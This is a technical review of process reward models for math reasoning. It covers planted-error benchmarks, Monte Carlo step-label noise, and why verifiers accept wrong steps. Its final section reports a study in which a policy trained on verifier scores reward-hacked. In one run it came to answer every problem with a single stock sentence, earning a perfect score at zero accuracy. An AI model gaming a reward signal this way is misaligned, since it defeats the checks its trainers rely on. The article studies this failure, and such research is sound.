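Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* by planting errors in PRM800K solutions that human annotators had judged fully correct. They told GPT-4o what kind of error to introduce into each solution, such as contradicting an earlier step, leaving out a necessary condition, using a theorem where it doesn't apply or confidently stating something false. They also included 165 sound alternative solutions to test whether verifiers accept an unfamiliar method.

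The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. The average solution has 13.4 steps, 2.1 of them wrong. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved more than 92% of the modifications, so some of the labels are probably mistaken.

In one example, the solution correctly reduces a product of four terms to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o then added eight steps, all labelled wrong, that start from the formula for a *sum* of sines. The formula is true and the next two steps apply it correctly, but it doesn't help with a product. The fifth of the eight steps contains the only false calculation, which gives the sum as √2 when it is about 1.31. The eighth no longer uses the sum and states the right answer, 1/8, without deriving it. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B scored the false calculation at 0.74. At a threshold of 0.5, it would accept the first seven of these steps and reject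 the eighth.

A "wrong" step in PRMBench can be false, unjustified or useless. Two of its nine categories test for redundant steps and circular reasoning, where each step may be valid on its own. A PRM that learned only whether steps are valid is likely to accept such steps. The two categories account for over a quarter of the wrong steps, judging by the average number in each category.

### Strict and lenient verifiers

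*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* gives the share of correct steps and the share of wrong steps in PRMBench that several verifiers judged correctly. The table adds two PRMs from Song and colleagues. ThinkPRM-7B and GenPRM-7B are generative verifiers, and GPT-4o is a general model prompted to act as one.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
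|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 5.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 69.3% | 4.6% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 41.8% | 17.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 20.3% | 69.9% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 9,109 wrong steps, more than two-thirds of the total. At most about 3,600 of these were redundant or circular, so it must also have accepted at least about 58% of the other wrong steps.

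GenPRM-7B has a much lower false acceptance rate, but it also rejects nearly half of all correct steps. Adding the percentage of correct steps a verifier accepts to the percentage of wrong steps it rejects measures how well it separates the two. A verifier that accepts steps at random scores 100 whatever share it accepts. If it accepts 80% of steps, for example, it accepts 80% of the correct ones and rejects 20% of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and GenPRM-7B both score about 126, so by this measure they are equally good at separating correct steps from wrong ones, and GenPRM-7B is just stricter. ThinkPRM-7B, at 134, and GPT-4o, at 141, do better. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B and Skywork-PRM-7B are at opposite ends of the table, but neither does much better than chance.

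Raising a PRM's threshold makes it accept fewer wrong steps but also reject more sound solutions. If false rejections were independent across steps, a sound ten-step solution would have a 62% chance of passing every check by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 16% chance with ThinkPRM-7B and a 0.2% chance with GenPRM-7B. False rejections probably cluster in certain solutions, though, so the actual pass rates would be higher.

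The false acceptance rate also depends on how researchers plant the errors. For *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write solutions with each step labeled by its role, such as breaking a problem into parts, deducing a result or checking earlier work. GPT-4o then added one of 20 types of error to each solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed solutions that looked implausible or lacked the intended error, leaving 2,995. On a 10% sample, Gemini agreed with human annotators 93.3% of the time.

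On this benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 57.1% of the wrong steps and rejected 9.2% of the correct ones. The first rate is lower than on PRMBench, and the second is twice as high. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model prompted to judge the steps, accepted 31.0% of the wrong steps and rejected 17.4% of the correct ones.

Li and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini tended to report errors too late in the solution, while Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B tended to report them too early.

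### Do natural and planted errors rank verifiers alike?

Published scores on both ProcessBench and PRMBench are available for seven PRMs. The PRMBench score is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct steps and one for identifying wrong steps. Each F1 score combines precision (the fraction of steps the verifier puts in a class that belong there) with recall (the fraction of steps in that class that it finds).

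| PRM | ProcessBench, average F1 | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 61.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 54.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 54.2 |

ProcessBench and PRMBench rank the PRMs in the same order, except that Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B falls from fifth on ProcessBench to last on PRMBench. But the gaps between the PRMs' scores are very different. Skywork-PRM-7B is 31 points behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on ProcessBench but almost level with it on PRMBench.

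That near-tie may not be real. Song and colleagues' breakdown by correct and wrong steps gives Skywork-PRM-7B a score of 36.2 instead of 65.1, which would put it last. The two scores can't come from the same set of verdicts, though a different threshold might explain the discrepancy. The breakdown is closer to the results on Li and colleagues' benchmark, where this PRM rejected 77.3% of correct steps.

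Two benchmarks of planted errors can also rank the same PRM differently. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B has the lowest score of the 14 PRMs on PRMBench but the second highest of six on Socratic-PRMBench.

PRMBench scores look closer together partly because even a useless verifier scores fairly high. A verifier that accepts every step gets an F1 of zero on ProcessBench but about 46 on PRMBench, where most steps are correct. A coin flip would score about 43 when Song and colleagues' formula is applied to their own mix of steps, so even Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, at 47.0, does slightly better than chance. Song and colleagues instead give 50 as the score for random guessing and conclude that some verifiers do worse than chance. Three volunteers who judged a sample of 450 problems scored 83.8, well above any of the PRMs.

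Planted errors let researchers test each type of mistake separately and in large numbers. ProcessBench doesn't allow this, because it contains only the errors that the twelve models happened to make, and only seven of its solutions to grade-school problems reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. It also records only the first error in each solution, so it can't be used to measure whether verifiers accept the wrong steps that follow.

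However, planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. The sine example ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x", which a model would write only if it had detected its mistake. Natural errors are better evidence of how a verifier will perform in use, as long as the policy makes mistakes similar to those of the models in the benchmark.

The rates are not directly comparable either. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejects 31% of wrong steps on PRMBench and locates the first error in 55% to 72% of flawed ProcessBench solutions, depending on the source. PRMBench counts every wrong step and includes redundant ones, so the difference doesn't show that natural errors are easier to catch.

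### Results since early 2025

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) provides the clearest test of progress on both benchmarks. It reports results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B after further training on pairs of correct and incorrect next steps. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps the model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.6% to 12.7%. The model became better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, not just stricter, because the percentages of correct steps accepted and wrong steps rejected now add up to 140 instead of 126. Its PRMBench score rose from 65.5 to 68.0, about level with the 72B version from 2025.

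The improvement did not carry over to natural errors. After the last round of training reported for ProcessBench, the verifier located the first error in 2 to 6 more of every 100 flawed solutions, but accepted 3 to 13 fewer of every 100 sound ones. F1 rose slightly on GSM8K, from 81.8 to 82.4, but fell on the other three sources, including from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. These figures assume that two columns in the paper's table are swapped for Omni-MATH, as they appear to be. The abstract nonetheless claims that F1 improved on both benchmarks. The difference between the benchmarks may arise because the training pairs and the PRMBench solutions both come from PRM800K, so the verifier may have become better mainly at judging solutions of that kind.

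Other recent PRMs are easier to train but not necessarily more accurate. The best verifier in *ScalePRM*, a 14-billion-parameter model, was trained on labels that required neither human annotators nor reference answers. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 67.5, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still uses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as a baseline, reports average improvements of 5.6% when the verifier guides search and 2.1% when it supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. These are gains in the policy's results, which a verifier can improve without accepting fewer wrong steps.

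None of these works ranks the PRMs of 2026, so the best current one may score higher. But in early 2025, trained PRMs scored lower than general reasoning models. When Zhang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions, it reached an average F1 of 87.9, almost ten points above their 72B PRM.

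## How do automatic step labels teach a verifier to accept wrong steps?

The four PRMs that located the fewest errors in ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers were all trained on automatic step labels. A program had inferred these labels from final answers, without a person or model checking the steps. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) proposed this method, called Monte Carlo labelling, as a replacement for human annotation. It made large training sets affordable, but it also labels many wrong steps as correct.

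### How Monte Carlo labelling works

To label the third step of a ten-step solution, a program keeps the problem and the first three steps, discards the rest, and has a policy finish the solution several times, usually eight. It then compares each final answer with the known answer. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If two of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. At eight per step, labeling all ten steps takes 80 continuations.

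Zhang and colleagues applied the method to about 500,000 problems with known answers. They had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each problem and sampled eight continuations from every step.

The label depends only on the number of continuations and on p, the chance that a single continuation reaches the right answer. No one examines the step itself, so a PRM trained on such labels is in effect a value model.

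### Two kinds of wrong label

If each continuation succeeds with probability p, a step gets the hard label "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k after k continuations. Suppose a step is wrong, but the policy recovers from it in one continuation out of five. With eight continuations, the step is labeled correct with probability 1 − 0.8^8 = 0.83. A correct step can also be mislabeled if the problem is so hard that only one continuation in twenty succeeds. All eight then fail with probability 0.95^8 = 0.66, and the step is labeled wrong.

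Sampling more continuations corrects the second mistake but makes the first more likely:

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Labelled correct, 8 continuations | 16 continuations | 64 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Soft labels don't solve the problem either. In these examples, the wrong step gets an average soft label of 0.20 and the correct step 0.05, so a PRM that learned these labels perfectly would score the wrong step higher.

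A continuation can reach the right answer after a wrong step by correcting the mistake. It can also do so without correcting it, either because the mistake doesn't affect the answer or because the policy can produce the answer without the derivation, as Mang and colleagues found for many competition problems. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is an extreme case, because nearly every continuation succeeds and both labels are 1. Sampling a thousand continuations instead of eight wouldn't change the labels, and a PRM that learns them perfectly learns to approve the step.

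### Comparing three sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the source of the labels matters by training PRMs on labels from sampled continuations (the Monte Carlo method), from a language model acting as a judge, and from the human annotators of PRM800K. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, labelled every step in the same 860,000 solutions that the Monte Carlo method labelled. The table gives ProcessBench results, with details for OlympiadBench problems.

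| Source of labels | Training solutions | GSM8K, F1 | OlympiadBench, first error located | OlympiadBench, sound solutions accepted | Average F1, all four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.4% | 93.8% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5 |
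| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |

The judge's lead of 6.4 points over the Monte Carlo method on the same solutions must come from the labels, since nothing else in the data differs. The comparison with human labels is less clean, because the annotators read different solutions. Even so, the PRM trained on human labels had the highest average with less than a third as many solutions. It also did best on olympiad problems, although the annotators had only labelled solutions to problems from MATH. (In best-of-eight tests, which count only final answers, the order of the last three PRMs reverses.)

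Monte Carlo labels gave the best result on GSM8K, where a capable policy rarely fails after a correct step. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo labels missed most errors and also rejected most sound solutions. The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data was far too lenient, so the same labelling method can lead a verifier to reject sound solutions or accept flawed ones, probably depending on the problems and the policy.

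When Zhang and colleagues tested the judge that labeled the training data, it located the first error in only 38.7% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions, while accepting 92.6% of the sound ones. It presumably accepted many wrong steps in the training data too, and the PRM trained on its labels is similarly lenient.

### Why a stricter threshold made results worse

One lucky continuation can be enough to label a wrong step correct, but requiring more successes did not help when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Using three million training examples, they tried every threshold from one to seven successes out of eight, and results on both ProcessBench and best-of-eight tests got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend labelling a step wrong only if all eight continuations fail.

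They don't explain this result, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. On a hard problem, for example, a continuation might succeed 30% of the time after a correct step and 20% after a wrong one. The last column is based on 80 correct steps and 20 wrong ones.

| Successes required out of 8 | Wrong steps labelled correct | Correct steps labelled wrong | Wrong labels per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
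| 1 | 83% | 6% | 21 |
| 2 | 50% | 26% | 30 |
| 4 | 6% | 81% | 66 |

The stricter threshold removes nearly all the false acceptances, but it creates many more false rejections because most steps are correct. Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first one labelled wrong, so a false rejection at step 2 puts the error in the wrong place and also discards all the later steps.

On easy problems, where continuations from a correct step succeed 90% of the time, requiring four successes would reject few correct steps and many wrong ones. A single threshold can't suit both easy and hard problems. The threshold that worked best overall is also the most lenient, so a training set built with it contains as many wrong steps labelled correct as the method can produce.

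### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods through consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels mark the same step as the first error, or if neither marks an error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. The PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

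Hard and soft labels did equally well before filtering, with an average F1 of 40.2 each in an early trial, but hard labels did substantially better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference. They argue that a step is either correct or not, and that soft labels blur this distinction by giving many correct steps values well below 1.

Their released PRMs learned from a larger set, which filtering had cut from three million examples to 1.5 million. The 7B version averaged an F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge that helped label its training data. The judge's verdicts alone probably can't explain this gap, so the Monte Carlo labels appear to have added information the judge lacked.

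The filter works well when the two methods make different mistakes. If all eight continuations from a correct step on a hard problem fail, the judge will usually still approve the step, and the filter removes the solution because the two labels disagree. The filter also removes the solution when the policy recovers from a wrong step but the judge rejects that step.

An error stays in the training data when both methods miss it. Suppose a solution divides by x without checking that x is not zero, but still gets the right answer. The continuations also reach the right answer, and the judge may miss the omission because it is so common. The solution then enters the training set with every step labelled correct. The judge and the policy both came from the Qwen family, which may have made them more likely to miss the same errors.

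Consensus filtering also has a less obvious drawback. If the judge objects to the crossed-out sixes in 16/64, the Monte Carlo labels still approve the step, so the filter discards the solution. The training set therefore contains very few invalid steps labelled "wrong" in solutions that reach the right answer. Yet the 7B PRM located more than half of the errors in such solutions in ProcessBench. It must have learned to recognise most of these errors from similar ones that led to wrong answers.

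### Finding the noise without a larger judge

A judge with 72 billion parameters may not be available, and relying on one limits the labels to what it can detect. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to clean up Monte Carlo labels using only the policy that produced them. To measure the noise, Ding and colleagues first had four open models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, label the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions by sampling eight continuations per step. They compared the first error in these labels with the one the experts had found. They also had each model attempt every problem 16 times from scratch and called its success rate "self-confidence".

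Labels that placed the error too early, rejecting a correct step, occurred mostly on problems the model rarely solved. Labels that placed it too late, accepting at least one wrong step, were concentrated on problems the model usually solved for the Qwen models, but were spread more evenly for the Llama models. Ding and colleagues attribute the Qwen pattern to those models' ability to correct errors. Replacing a weak policy with a strong one should therefore reduce false rejections, but it does not remove false acceptances, because a strong policy can repair more of the wrong steps it receives.

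On problems that a model usually solved, its labels tended to place the error slightly after where it actually occurred. Ding and colleagues therefore use soft labels for the last two steps before the apparent error and hard labels for the earlier ones. They also divide each soft label by the model's self-confidence, capping the result at 1, so that a weak model's low success rates don't make correct steps look wrong.

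Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time, and continuations from the five steps of a flawed solution succeed at rates of 1, 0.875, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Hard labels would mark the first four steps as correct. The new labels are 1, 1, 0.63, 0.31 and 0. If the real error is in step 4, the new labels at least train the PRM to give that step a lower score than hard labels would.

The method uses only 6% of the computation of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling, partly because it samples continuations only for solutions with wrong answers. If the model usually solves a problem, its solutions with right answers go into the training set with every step labelled correct, including any flawed steps, which the method doesn't check for. Ding and colleagues found that flawed reasoning behind right answers was less common on problems the model usually solved. This fits the low but nonzero rate of such solutions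 on the easiest ProcessBench problems.

### When the policy corrects itself

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) address self-correction more directly in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They argue that a step's Monte Carlo label depends on which policy continues from it, even though the step's correctness can't. In their comparison, hard labels from seven Qwen models matched the human labels in PRM800K on only 61% to 67% of steps. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did no better than one with 1.5 billion.

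To fix this, they have a language model read every successful continuation and decide whether it explicitly revises or contradicts the step. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. This is easier than judging the step itself, because the mistake is already identified in the continuation. Agreement with the human labels rose to 67–71%.

About three labels in ten were still wrong, so explicit self-correction explains only part of the noise. Some of the remaining errors come from correct steps after which the policy couldn't finish the solution. The check also misses cases like 16/64, where no continuation corrects anything.

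To deal with the remaining noise, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels and have it score the same steps. Where the score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with the score, then start training again. They do this three times, lowering the threshold each time. The procedure assumes that a large disagreement is more likely to be a mistake in the label than in the PRM. This may hold for isolated mistakes, but if every example of an invalid shortcut is labeled "correct", the PRM will learn to score the shortcut as correct, and the procedure will leave those labels unchanged.

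In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution divides by 3 and then by 7, leaving 481, which it treats as prime. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the answer is 3 + 37 = 40, not 484. The PRM trained on uncorrected labels scored the false step 88.9 out of 100. Removing self-corrected continuations lowered the score to 42.6, and the repeated training lowered it to 35.8. In another example, the first PRM gave a correct conversion from base 3 to base 10 only 40.3, while the final one gave it 89.1.

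The next table compares the two clean-up methods with human labels on ProcessBench.

| Training labels | MATH, first error located | MATH, sound accepted | OlympiadBench, first error located | OlympiadBench, sound accepted | Average F1, all four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, uncorrected (Xie and colleagues) | 21.5% | 77.8% | 12.6% | 60.1% | 30.4 |
| Self-corrected continuations removed | 41.9% | 78.5% | 22.5% | 61.2% | 44.3 |
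| Removed, then repeated training | 55.2% | 79.8% | 35.8% | 60.5% | 57.4 |
| Ding and colleagues, 197,000 solutions | 58.6% | 73.6% | 44.2% | 47.8% | 59.1 |
| Human annotators (Zhang and colleagues) | 48.0% | 90.1% | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |

With Xie and colleagues' corrections, the PRM located a much larger share of errors without rejecting sound solutions more often, so it did not just become stricter. This is good evidence that self-correction had been teaching it to accept wrong steps.

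The PRMs trained with the two clean-up methods have a higher average F1 than the one trained on human labels, but only because F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for locating errors and one for accepting sound solutions. The ordinary average of those accuracies over the four sources is 65.7 for the PRM trained on human labels, 60.8 for Xie and colleagues' final PRM and 59.8 for Ding and colleagues'. On OlympiadBench, Xie and colleagues' PRM located errors as often as the one trained on human labels but accepted far fewer sound solutions. The clean-up methods have reduced false acceptance considerably, but Monte Carlo labels still cause false rejections on hard problems.

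(The abstract of *SCAN* describes an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1. The lower figure belongs to a Qwen model prompted to judge the steps without any PRM training, so it doesn't measure how much the clean-up itself contributed.)

### Labels that depend on a few successes

Positive labels that rest on only one or two successful continuations are the most suspect. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies such labels in a dataset for PRMs that judge reasoning about images. The dataset contains 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million steps and 16 continuations per step. A step is labeled positive if at least one of its continuations succeeds, and only 3.57% of steps are labeled negative.

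Researchers trained process reward models (PRMs) on three subsets, each a quarter of the data, and tested them against human step labels. The first subset was random, the second contained the solutions with the lowest average success rates, and the third favoured solutions with both positive and negative labels. The third subset produced the best PRM and the random subset the worst.

The low-success quarter did worse than the mixed one even though it contained slightly more negative labels (12.6% of steps against 11.0%). Its average success rate was lower, at 0.60 against 0.72. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that many of its positive labels belonged to wrong steps from which a few continuations had recovered by chance. They then selected solutions that had both kinds of label and whose positive steps had high success rates. One of the two models they trained did as well on a tenth of the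 data, chosen this way, as on the full dataset.

However, a correct step on a hard problem would also have a low success rate, and the experiment doesn't distinguish such steps from wrong steps followed by lucky recoveries. Selecting for high success rates may remove difficult but valid reasoning along with the lucky recoveries. It also keeps invalid steps that never affect the answer, because their success rates are close to 1.

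Li, Huang and colleagues support their selection rule with a mathematical model in which random noise flips each label with probability η. Let q be the probability an ideal PRM would give that a step is correct. Apart from a factor for how the PRM represents the step, the average squared size of the training update from that step is (1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η. Without noise, this is q(1 − q), which is largest when the step is hardest to judge. If noise flips a quarter of the labels, the first term disappears, and the size of the update no longer depends on how much the step could teach the PRM.

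This model treats label noise as random, an acknowledged simplification because real noise varies from step to step. Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large dataset, but if the labels approve the same kind of invalid step every time, more data only teaches the verifier more firmly to accept it.

### Is the error variance or bias?

An estimate can be wrong by chance (variance) or wrong on average (bias). More samples reduce variance but not bias. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li et al., AAAI 2026) attributes the error in Monte Carlo labels to variance. This seems to contradict the work on self-correction, according to which the labels are biased.

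Each continuation either succeeds or fails, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If V is the policy's true chance of success from a step, the soft label from N continuations has an average of V, so it is unbiased. Its variance is V(1 − V)/N, the lowest possible for an unbiased estimate based on the same N results.

With eight continuations and V = 0.5, a step's label has a standard deviation of 0.18, so labels of 0.3 and 0.7 for the same step would not be unusual. To reduce this noise without extra sampling, Sun and colleagues mix each step's label with the next step's label. A step's value equals the average value of the steps that the policy might write after it, so the mixture is still correct on average. Its variance is about the same as that of a label from ten continuations.

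They tested the method with best-of-n selection and with beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. With 32 samples per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8% for a verifier built on a DeepSeek model but left it at 29.0% for one built on a Qwen model. These tests measure only whether final answers are correct, so they don't show whether the verifiers accepted fewer wrong steps.

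The two claims are compatible because they compare the labels with different things. Sun and colleagues take the policy's success rate, V, as the truth. Xie and colleagues take the truth to be whether the step is correct, which can be written as y = 1 for a correct step and y = 0 for a wrong one. Measured against y, the average squared error of a soft label has two parts:

V(1 − V)/N + (V − y)²

The first part is the variance that Sun and colleagues reduce. The second is the squared gap between the policy's chance of success and the step's correctness, and it doesn't contain N.

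| Step | V | y | Variance, 8 continuations | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but one continuation in five recovers | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Correct, but the problem is very hard | 0.05 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the example of the crossed-out sixes, the Monte Carlo label estimates the policy's success perfectly but is completely wrong about the step. Xie and colleagues' comparison with human labels supports the same conclusion, since the disagreement persisted however many continuations they sampled. Sun and colleagues' proof doesn't cover hard labels, which most of these PRMs learn from. A hard label averages 1 − (1 − V)^N, which is 0.83 when V is 0.2 and N is 8, so it is biased even as an estimate of the policy's success.

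Sun and colleagues are therefore right about value models, whose purpose is to predict success. But a verifier should detect invalid steps, and reducing the variance only makes the prediction of success more precise. Determining whether a step is valid requires evidence about the step itself, such as a human label, a judge's verdict or a continuation that openly corrects it.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids the conflict by training one model to give two scores. The first score predicts whether the step is correct, and its training labels come from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The second predicts the chance of reaching the right answer, and its training can use Monte Carlo labels.

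They also found that an ordinary PRM detected errors on PRMBench better than a value model in the early steps, but worse in the later ones. We would expect this if recovery is the problem, because a policy has more opportunity to repair an early mistake than a late one.

Chen and colleagues choose among solutions by adding the two scores, with a weight on the second. This improved accuracy in best-of-n selection, but an invalid step such as the crossed-out sixes can still get a high total, because its high chance of success offsets its low score for correctness.

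## What makes a wrong step look right to a verifier?

PRMs trained on human labels also accept wrong steps, so noisy automatic labels can't be the whole explanation. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K failed to locate the first error in 64% of flawed OlympiadBench solutions. The mix of labels in PRM800K may be part of the reason.

### A training set of mostly correct steps

According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. One wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. If each step independently had a 73.1% chance of being correct, a six-step solution would be error-free only 15% of the time.

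Most PRMs are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises each step separately. The penalty for a score of s is −log s if the step is correct and −log(1 − s) if it is wrong. Suppose a PRM can't distinguish between the steps in some group, and 73.1% of them are correct. It minimises the average penalty by giving them all a score of 0.731. At a threshold of 0.5, it then accepts every step in the group, including the 26.9% that are wrong.

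A PRM may accept a step despite weak evidence of an error if most of the steps it was trained on were correct. In PRM800K, correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 2.7 to 1. Suppose a warning sign, such as an unexplained change of sign, is twice as common among wrong steps as among correct ones. A step with this warning sign still has a 58% chance of being correct, which gives a score of 0.58. If the PRM were trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, it would give the same step 0.33 and reject it.

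A score of 0.58 is accurate for this mix of data, since 58% of such steps are correct. It becomes a problem when false acceptance does more harm than false rejection, or when the PRM scores solutions with more errors than those it was trained on. In an ideal PRM, imbalance multiplies the odds for every step by the same factor, so it can explain why a wrong step passes a threshold but not why it outscores a sound one.

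*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that the loss is partly to blame for bad rankings too, because it never compares two possible next steps in the same solution. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance, however, and some of its results suggest that the effect is limited. Its main example, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, learned from Zhang and colleagues' filtered automatic labels and not from PRM800K. Further training on pairs of one correct and one wrong step, with the ordinary loss, lowered the share of wrong steps it accepted on PRMBench only from 69.3% to 67.0%. If imbalance were the main cause, balanced pairs should have helped more. (The full method, which compares the two steps in each pair, lowered the share much further.)

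### Features that accompany correct steps

A PRM that can't check the mathematics in a step can still lower its training loss by using other features that predict the label. Song, Song and colleagues (2026; not the PRMBench team) suggest in *Causal Reward Adjustment* that these include writing style, step length and stock phrases. In their example, a PRM gives a score of 0.973 to a step stating that 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number can satisfy.

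They describe the problem as confounding. Style and correctness become linked if annotators tend to approve steps written in a certain style, or if such steps are more often correct in the training data. In the extreme case, nearly all steps in that style are labeled "correct" and nearly all others are labeled "wrong". The PRM's best prediction is then the probability that a step has the style, whatever its mathematics.

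Real labels are much less one-sided, so this case shows how the mechanism could work but not how strong it is. A single high score for an impossible inequality also isn't enough to tell why the PRM gave it. The PRM may have responded to the style of the step, or it may have failed to compare 5 with −5. Researchers have to vary the style and the mathematics independently to separate these explanations.

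### Rewording solutions and corrupting them

In *Reward Under Attack* (ICML 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues used GPT-4o to change ProcessBench solutions or their questions in eight ways, and recorded how the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B moved. GPT-4o also checked that each change had worked as intended, and the researchers reviewed cases in which the score moved by more than 0.5.

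| Change | Qwen PRM, average change in score | Skywork PRM, average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |

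The first four changes left the mathematics intact and barely moved the scores. In one example of a false assumption, GPT-4o took a remainder calculation and added the claim that a and b are both greater than 20. False assumptions like this lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average, but the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15.

The Qwen PRM's score changed by −0.78 on average. It often fell by a full point, but for a substantial number of solutions it hardly changed. If every change had been either −1 or 0, this average would mean that the PRM failed to detect the false assumption in 22% of cases.

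The Skywork PRM reacts only slightly, partly because of what its scores mean. Tiwari and colleagues treat them as estimates of the chance of success and use the last one, whereas they use the lowest step score for the Qwen PRM. An unnecessary assumption in step 1 may not affect the answer, in which case a value model should still predict success at the end. The Skywork PRM may therefore have predicted the outcome correctly even though it failed to flag invalid reasoning.

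The results for swapped questions are inconsistent. According to the main text, the Skywork PRM reliably lowers its scores for them, most often by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM's scores mostly stay high. But in the appendix table, the Qwen PRM's scores fall more on average, by 0.32 against 0.20 for Skywork. An average fall of 0.20 is hard to reconcile with a typical fall of 0.8, so the paper doesn't establish which PRM handles swapped questions better.

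### Training a policy on the scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues then used PRM scores as the only reward in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on problems from AIME 2024. One run used a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, and the other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

With the Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had come to answer every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

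To find out what had raised the Skywork scores, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's AIME 2025 solutions and reworded them without changing the mathematics in them.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style and the rest to content, but accuracy stayed near zero, so the remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning. Rewording may preserve other features that raise the score, such as a solution's length or the way it builds up to an answer. The researchers also don't report how rewording affects solutions from the untrained policy, so some of the drop might come from the rewording itself.

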